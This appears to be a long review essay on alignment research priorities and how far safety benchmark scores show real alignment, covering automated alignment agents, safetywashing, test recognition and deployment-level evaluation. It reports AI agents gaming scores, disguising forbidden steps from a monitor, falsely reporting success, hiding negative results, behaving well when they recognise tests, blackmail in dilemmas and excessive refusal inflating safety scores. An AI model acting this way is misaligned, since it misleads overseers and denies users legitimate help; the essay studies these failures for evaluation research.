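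A field can fill up with easy problems even if nobody prefers them. Suppose that 100 people start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one, and that each year 80% of those on the easy problem and 40% of those on the hard one stay. After three years, 51 people are left on the easy problem and 6 on the hard one. Wentworth adds that newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, and turn to something else without quite noticing. The post also suggests that company leaders favour whichever theory of alignment lets them keep building.

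Wentworth admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong ones. The post therefore explains this pattern without showing that it exists. Wentworth also says that university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good, have been the main route into alignment. A commenter with figures from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates and that safety student groups ranked sixth among sources of applicants. But people usually come to MATS later in their careers, so some of them may have first heard of alignment through a club.

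Some replies to Wentworth defend tractable work because it provides feedback. On this view, people reason badly through long abstract arguments when nothing corrects them, and researchers who run experiments find their mistakes sooner. One commenter says the field wasted years on theory, some of it about imaginary systems with unlimited computing power, before experimenting on real models. Others answer that such simplifications are normal in computer science, and that critics of the theory have no better way to predict the behaviour of a system far more intelligent than people.

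Another reply is that nobody knows which problems are important. Leading theorists disagree about what makes alignment hard, so someone who sticks with a hard problem may be working on an irrelevant one. Alice may also have given up too early. A commenter argues that the known objections to work on latent knowledge and debate apply in the worst case and don't rule out an imperfect combination of methods that works well enough.

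The history of AI offers some support for this. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of understanding, but those networks later produced most of the progress. Wentworth replied that every field has poor work, but that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. The commenter answered that the popular work on AI capabilities had often been the wrong work too. Academics largely ignored some of the most important early results on making models larger. Both thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might be on the right track, though Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field is likely to have.

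Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments which wait for strong evidence will neglect harms that are hard to study. Their example is social bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hateful statements about a group, and can easily see whether they have succeeded. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or worse character, which is harder to spot. A developer who looked only for hateful statements would think the training had removed the bias.

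The example shows that a visible improvement can hide a remaining fault. It also shows that difficulty of measurement can be temporary, since researchers found ways to test for the subtler bias that Casper and colleagues describe. Some of the people they criticise object that nobody can estimate the size of an unmeasured risk without data. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay limits on what developers may build, but they see it as a reason to introduce rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents or let outsiders assess a model. Their paper is about government policy and doesn't test whether researchers misjudge alignment techniques.

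Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until someone solves it. They will release a system despite problems they don't recognise. Solving a legible problem could therefore do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems that nobody in charge has noticed. Dai concludes that the most valuable work is to make those problems understandable, and adds that researchers and funders probably overlook them too.

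A problem can be legible without being measurable. Any minister can grasp that an AI system might lie to its makers, but measuring how often it does so is difficult. Wentworth's idea of an easy problem differs from both, since Bob can make visible progress on debate without a good measure of whether debate would keep a powerful system honest. Even if all three arguments are correct, they support different remedies: better measurements for some problems, longer grants for others, and clearer explanations for the rest.

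Several readers doubted Dai's assumption that leaders hold back a system when they know of an unsolved problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another distrusted any argument that plainly useful work is harmful because of how others will respond to it. Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could defend themselves in the same way. Dai also discusses a counterargument attributed to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training on human feedback, that researchers may have to solve legible problems first to learn how to solve the others.

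Dai's assumption could be tested, for instance by comparing what companies knew about their models' faults with how long they delayed each release, but the discussion contains only individual cases. In a later post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai suggests that leaders should assume there are important safety problems they can't see. This is a sensible warning, but it gives leaders no way to tell when such problems have been solved.

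## Does automating alignment research strengthen the pull towards measurable problems?

Developers have begun to give research work to AI agents, models that can write code and run experiments over many steps with little supervision. Automatic scores help agents both in training and in research. During training, developers can reward an agent each time a program confirms that its answer is right, which gives it far more practice than experts could mark by hand. When the agent does research, it can try an idea, check the score and try again hundreds of times without waiting for a person to judge the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the possibility that this kind of training makes AI systems better at capabilities research than at alignment research. Within alignment research, it could likewise make agents better at problems that can be scored automatically than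 at other problems. Agents would then speed up work on measurable problems, which would add to researchers' existing preference for studying them.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how much agents depend on a score. They gave AI models eight problems in AI research and compared the computing time each model's experiments needed with the time the best human expert needed for the same result. On four of the problems, they repeated the test without showing the models how their work was scored. Without the scoring information, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert's efficiency to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four problems are too few for either drop to be statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so hiding it might have slowed them just as much. Both models built their own tests to compensate, but Opus 4.5's often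 predicted the real score poorly.

### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to correct ten faults in AI models. The ten were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deception, making unsupported claims, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting loopholes in a goal and concealing uncertainty. They chose these faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. For each fault, they picked three to five benchmarks and a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

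Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any result, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive its scores. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions, and they could read one another's results. On each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated the closed fraction, the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the training had closed:

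$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for $n$ benchmarks is

$$G = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \text{closed}(b)\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose one method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, while another closes 40% on all three. Their ordinary averages are both about 40%, but their geometric means are 15% and 40%. A method scores zero if it leaves the model's score on any benchmark at or below its starting point, so an agent can't succeed by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, its arithmetic or its ability to follow instructions.

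The agents raised the score for all ten faults. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap, and the best against sycophancy about 26%. To see whether the gains carried over, Chen and colleagues tested each fault in a new setting, using held-out tests that the agents had not seen. The test for hidden instructions used a model with tools. The test for power seeking was milder, because it used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

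The last check used Petri, an automated auditing tool. One AI model invented a scenario and talked to the target model for one, three or five turns, and a judge model rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Nobody had used Petri to select these methods, so this is the most independent of the checks. But the auditor's instructions named the fault to look for. The auditor could invent new scenarios, but it wasn't looking for unlisted faults, such as the imaginary office assistant's false reports of success.

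Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to propose training methods. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted written ideas that they could not revise, while the agents tested about 150 methods per fault and received a score after each. The best of 150 noisy results also tends to look better than it is. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a first attempt can easily leave one benchmark unimproved. Repeated feedback may therefore explain the agents' lead as much as the quality of their ideas does.

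An AI monitor searched the agents' work for cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) in which it confirmed cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In the others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss more cheating by an agent that was.

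### Several measures are better than one

In a separate experiment, a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark on hidden instructions. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on the second. Three more teams each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark and improved on it, but their average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero. A reviewer who saw only the optimised scores would have counted all four teams as successful.

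Excessive refusal inflated some of the scores too. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, using Petri to score ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. The highest-scoring version reached 48 out of 100, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check reached only 22. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 failed the one for excessive refusal. Chen and colleagues had prepared that check because they expected this side effect, and they would have missed one they did not expect.

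A method can pass testing despite a measured side effect. The reported methods lowered the model's instruction-following score for all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. They passed because the test was too small to distinguish any single drop of that size from chance, although chance is a less likely explanation for drops in all ten cases.

A higher rank did not always mean a safer model in the audits. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. On deception, the harm rating was 7.5 for the untrained model, 5.4 for a mid-ranked method and 5.7 for the top-ranked one. On hidden instructions, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods already achieved nearly all the improvement. Chen and colleagues audited only eight methods, and the small models may have reached the limit of what they could learn.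 Still, if agents spend most of their time on the upper half of such a ranking, they can improve scores many times without making models much safer.

### What the benchmarks leave out

These experiments support using several different measures, but they can't help with a fault that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues say that without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. New and rare faults are the most likely to lack one, including some that were too minor in weaker models to deserve a test. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the version on Anthropic's research blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which on its own could be read as a claim about alignment failures in general. Anthropic also says in its summary that nobody tested whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks.

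Such projects can also produce a lot of evidence very quickly. The agents wrote up 1,601 methods, while Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers in six years of conference proceedings. Chen and colleagues reported all 1,601 methods in one paper, so a count of papers would hardly change. If laboratories published each method separately, or if a review counted methods instead of papers, scored work on training would outnumber everything else by even more.

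Many of these methods were similar. Of the methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own better answers. Of those against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In one experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea to start from, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. It would be wrong to count 150 variations on one method as independent findings.

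Cheap research on measurable problems need not crowd out other alignment research. A laboratory might have six people who tune models against benchmarks and four who carry out audits. If agents take over the tuning, the laboratory can move all six to audits, or it can keep them on benchmark work, building more benchmarks and checking what the agents produce. Chen and colleagues propose something closer to the second arrangement, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the results. An agent costs about \$4 an hour and a researcher \$150, so a manager who wants quick results has an obvious reason to choose that arrangement.

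### Can agents help where there is no score?

Bowkis and colleagues worry more that agents will make unnoticed mistakes on problems without scores than that they will neglect those problems. They call a research task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether there is a bus in a photograph, though few people could define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In alignment research, these include judging how far to trust a proxy, and combining studies that share assumptions into an overall estimate of risk.

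If developers train an agent on people's ratings of its alignment research, it stops making the mistakes that raters notice and keeps making those they overlook. Its research can then become more convincing without becoming more accurate, even if the agent has no hidden aims. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. If an agent invents a flawed metric, all later work that optimises the metric inherits the flaw.

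Human researchers also make mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a first serious error. Their evidence comes from current models that were given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. This behaviour was easy to recognise because no honest solution existed, so the results show that agents will present bad work as good, but not that experts would miss it on a harder question.

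*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gave a more hopeful answer a year earlier. Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. It may not produce a single score, but researchers can test each interpretation with another experiment, and people have a fairly good record of judging such work. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, such as asking whether a plan for controlling a future system makes sense, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work.

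Researchers could, for instance, keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities, working with the system, arrive at the same results. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help readers spot them. Methods that passed such tests might help people judge alignment research on questions nobody has answered yet.

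Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, using finished research that the models haven't seen and questions that only experts can answer. But they question how much success would prove, because assistance that works on string theory may fail on predictions about a superhuman AI system. Nobody can directly measure whether it fails there without already being able to judge the predictions. Carlsmith accepts that known answers are scarcest in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, but expects to learn a lot by studying how AI behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones. Carlsmith's plan also starts with work that people can already check, so it could tilt the literature further towards measurable problems for some time before it helped with the others.

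Researchers can sometimes turn a hard problem into one with a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using agents for research on scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Bowkis and colleagues note that in current work of this kind, people devise the metric and agents optimise it. The researchers still have to make the most difficult judgment, which is whether the metric represents what people care about.

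*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) looked mostly at research without such a metric. It tested eight AI systems on 100 tasks based on published papers from seven scientific fields, and 70 of the tasks had no score that a program could compute. An AI judge examined all 800 attempts and found that in 82.5% the agent wrote down a critical flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion anyway. In 78%, the agent exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results. The judge agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 attempts (kappa of 0.75), but Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of labels that includes the ignored flaws.

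The agents' research was sometimes unsound even when it was scored. In one of the 30 scored tasks, an agent was supposed to learn from data how to solve a type of equation. It found the exact solution in the task's instructions and submitted that without looking at the data. Fei and colleagues don't compare the scored and unscored tasks, because the two groups came from different mixes of fields and called for different kinds of discovery, so their results can't show whether agents do worse without a score. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem across the literature on automated research, where differences in tasks and benchmarks make studies hard to compare. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the same four problems with and without a visible score, but when they hid the score from the models, they still used it to judge how well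 the models had done.

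## When does a better score mean a better-aligned model?

AI agents can now raise many safety scores within hours, so it matters more whether the models' behaviour also improves. As with the imaginary technique C, a score can rise for several reasons while the model's behaviour after release stays the same.

### Scores that rise with general ability

A larger model trained with more computing power usually knows more and reasons better. It may then do better on a safety test simply because the questions require knowledge or reasoning. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out a way to check for this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models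 differed most. This gave each model a capability score:

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In all the tests below, a higher score means safer behaviour.

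| Safety test | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist attempts to get round its safety training | −0.31 |
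| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harm and power seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, pairs of ability tests correlated at 0.68 on average. Around half of the safety tests tracked ability closely, so a developer could raise those scores by building a larger model and present the result as safety progress. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

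A high correlation does not show why the two scores rise together. A model that knows more may really be less likely to mislead people. Ren and colleagues reply that if ability alone will fix a problem, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that remain as models improve. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that measures nothing would also have a low correlation.

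Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas papers on alignment techniques usually compare one model before and after training. That removes differences in size, but the training may still have made the model more capable. One common measure of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, can mislead for this reason. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth, and lower is better. For the answer a model chooses, it splits into two terms:

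$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. After training, it is right 90% of the time but always states 99% confidence. Its score improves to about 0.10, although it has become overconfident. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20.

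### Tests that share a name

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, extended this work to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They asked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Ability benchmarks mostly did. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. Benchmarks labelled as testing ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to tests of ability than to one another.

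A model can score higher on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, without becoming less biased. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may hold a stereotype about men, or may reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked scores on other bias benchmarks, so training that improves reasoning could look like training that reduces bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

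The choice of questions matters too. Ren and colleagues found that BBQ scores tracked ability (0.77) when the passage gave enough information to answer, but not when it left the answer open (−0.37). A reported improvement "on BBQ" is therefore not very informative unless readers know which questions and which score were used.

Whether two benchmarks agree can depend more on how they are scored than on what they test. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple-choice questions, exact matching or an AI judge. When they divided the benchmarks into AI-judged and all others, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks, but a shared subject did not. When they treated the three formats separately, both mattered, but format still mattered more. If a technique improves three benchmarks that all use an AI judge, the model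 may have learned to write in a style that such judges score highly.

Benchmarks can agree weakly without being bad, because "safety" covers many kinds of behaviour, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 study by OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, compared OpenAI's models on a large set of alignment tests and also found weak agreement, with an average correlation of only about 0.11 between tests. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, more than chance would produce but far less than the 71% that Ren and colleagues found for tests of ability.

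*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that the 37 alignment behaviours it examined share a general factor, much as abilities do. But it tested them all within one framework, and the results on scoring format suggest that a common method can itself make behaviours look related. The OpenAI study could err in the other direction, because models from a single company may differ too little to show strong correlations. For now, a gain on one alignment test is weak evidence of a gain on another.

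### Scoring rules that reward the wrong change

Some scores improve when a model gives the same answer to everything. R-Judge shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks which records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

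$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records, $\pi$, is 0.527, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that five of 21 real models scored below this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Training could therefore raise their scores by making them label everything unsafe. Under balanced accuracy, which gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight, that constant answer would score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

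Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails for lack of skill counts as safe. The safest of 18 models on this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe. Wang and colleagues don't show that lack of skill explains its AgentHarm result, but we can't rule that out from the score alone.

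A score can also rise because a model has learned the format of a test. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves a logic puzzle but loses the mark because it breaks a complicated formatting rule. Training it to follow the rule would raise its "reasoning" score without improving its reasoning. Bean and colleagues, whose review the institute summarised, found that 21% of benchmarks require structured output, such as a particular file format. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately.

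### Pass rates and known risks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* classified 210 safety benchmarks by the risks they cover and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks that their designers specified in advance. Another 33 look for new forms of expected risks, and only two look for unforeseen behaviour. A technique could do well on nearly all of these benchmarks and still create a new fault, as the imaginary company's training did when it taught the office assistant to report success on failed tasks.

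The review found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Pass rates also don't reflect how often users will make each kind of request.

To show why this matters, the review combined refusal rates with a rough estimate of how often each kind of request appears in real conversations:

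$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Its example includes Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected failures per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.7 |
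| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 12 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 115 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but the expected number of failures differs by a factor of almost ten. One further round of training might raise refusals on self-harm to 100%, while another might raise refusals on sexual content by one percentage point. The first would raise the average of the four refusal rates about twice as much as the second, but by the calibrated figures, the second would prevent about 50 times as many failures.

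That doesn't make the second round better, since a bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and WildChat's users may not be typical. Exposure also depends on factors unrelated to alignment. In another of the review's examples, about teenagers' conversations after suicide attempts, two models gave inadequate answers equally often (12.5%), but the estimated burden of harm was 14 times higher for one, mainly because far more teenagers use it. Calibrated figures help a company decide which failures to work on first, but to judge whether training improved a model's behaviour, the company should hold the number and mix of requests constant.

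### Training close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues studied a more direct way to raise a score, which is to train on cases that resemble the test. Their dilemmas invited the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 dilemmas in which the model simply did nothing wrong reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell much further when the researchers changed the answers so that the model also reasoned about its values.

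Training on near-copies of the test produced a near-perfect score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits that looked for other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had used it for two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments are better evidence than this comparison.

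Kutasov and colleagues accept that it can be sensible to train a model on the same kind of case the test uses when that case is the whole problem. For example, if users have found a particular jailbreak, a developer can train the model against it and check that the jailbreak no longer works.

The success of the researchers' better method, training the model to advise users who face ethical dilemmas, depended heavily on how they wrote the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, an AI model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training. So not all training on ethical advice carries over. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested a related idea on small models and reports that behaviour carries over better when training includes the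 reasons for it. One experiment trained a model on mathematics questions to put its final answer in a box, then tested whether it did so on other questions.

### Models that recognise tests, and testers who adapt

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 20% of the dilemmas it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 15%. If training only teaches it to recognise three quarters of them, the measured rate will fall to 5%, but its behaviour in real use will not change.

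Recognition can also distort a score in the other direction. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated their dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI character in science fiction might. A model could then behave worse in the test than in an office. As a precaution, they used models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the models couldn't have read about them, but a model could still notice that a situation looks contrived.

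Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to deal with the problem by including tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, this one did better on 44 of 53 tests built separately from the training data, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. On the 16 tests that used real data, it did better on 14, by an average of 3.6 points.

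The gain on real data makes it less likely that test recognition explains the whole improvement. But the averages imply a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests, three times the gain on real data. Test recognition could explain some of that difference, but artificial tests may also offer easier ways to improve, or the model may have started out better on real requests and had less room to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out test recognition.

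A fixed test has a further weakness as evidence that a model can withstand attack, because real attackers can change their approach after a failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that published defences that had scored well on fixed tests mostly failed against testers who adapted to them. Showing that a model can withstand determined attackers therefore requires testing it against such attackers, since a good score on a fixed set of attacks supports a claim only about those attacks.

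### From the model to the product

Even an accurate score for a model may not describe the product that people use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, distinguish four levels of evidence: properties that training gives the model, its responses to fixed inputs, its conduct over a conversation, and the behaviour of a whole system in an organisation. They write deployed behaviour as

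$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is the software around it (instructions, memory and tools, for example) and $C$ is the setting, including the users and any human oversight. In their illustration, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on its first reply. The other makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give both clinics the same score.

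To see how much the surrounding instructions matter, the researchers gave three leading models four different sets of instructions and had trained coders judge 180 conversations. The set that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top of the scale for this behaviour and had no measurable effect on another. None of the 16 alignment benchmarks the researchers examined scored this behaviour.

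The formula shows that $M$ does not determine $B$, but a score for the model could still be a useful guide. If a technique made a model more honest in nearly every product built on it, a buyer could reasonably rely on a test of the model. Developers could test whether this happens by running the same before-and-after comparison in several products.

Evaluators can also judge the same work both automatically and by hand. METR did this with an AI agent's work on 18 tasks from open-source software projects in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). The code passed the automated tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers found none of the passing solutions ready to use without changes, because of missing tests, formatting problems or generally poor code. The study tested an older model's ability rather than its alignment, but alignment researchers could run a similar check by having people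 read a sample of the answers that a program marked as safe.

### When a score deserves trust

The OpenAI experiment shows how researchers can rule out other explanations for a better score. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it only for being helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they chose for this comparison, so the first model's gains came from what they rewarded and not just from the conversations. They also trained a model to behave well only in conversations about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, such as deception and cheating on programming tasks. Those gains are stronger evidence of better alignment than gains on health tests would have been. Similarly, the evidence for the methods that Anthropic's agents developed was stronger when those methods also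 worked on unseen tests.

Refusals explained at most part of the gain. On the alignment tests, the new model refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary one. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is a real drawback for users. But on requests that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Greater ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. The new model also scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that the training did not harm the model's abilities, but by Ren and colleagues' reasoning, greater ability could also have raised some of the alignment scores. OpenAI's staff also built both the model and several of the tests, and outsiders cannot rerun the internal tests.

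A large number of tests is reassuring only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose that $n$ tests estimate the same improvement, each with an error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If each test's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the errors are unrelated, the average error across ten tests has a standard deviation of $0.32\sigma$. If the errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because all ten tests use the same AI judge, it is $0.74\sigma$, and adding more tests of that kind could not bring it below $0.71\sigma$. Adding one test with a different scoring method would be better.

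After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with scores on a separate jailbreak test that used different requests. This is useful but modest evidence that the two tests measure the same tendency to comply with harmful requests, because the interval is wide and both tests used AI judges from the same company. Neither test provides much information about honesty.

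Small samples can easily suggest relationships that don't exist. When Wang and colleagues had results for only seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to do worse at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of all possible groups of seven from those 18 show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

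Researchers should therefore state how uncertain their scores are, but only 16% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Stating uncertainty matters most when good models score almost the same. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become poor at separating the best models, so a small lead might reflect only the wording of the instructions.

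The imaginary company's refusal rate rose from 80% to 95% on 500 requests, and a simple 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 11 to 19 percentage points. The company can therefore be confident that the new model would refuse more requests of the same kind. It can't tell from the interval whether those requests resemble the ones real criminals make, or whether the model has started to lie about its work.

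Answering those questions takes a different kind of evidence, so agreement with an audit is valuable. But an audit is still a stand-in, and Anthropic itself describes automated audits as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Once a developer chooses methods by how well they do in an audit, the audit becomes another test to train towards, and the developer needs a new audit.

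## How much can red-team findings and expert judgment prove?

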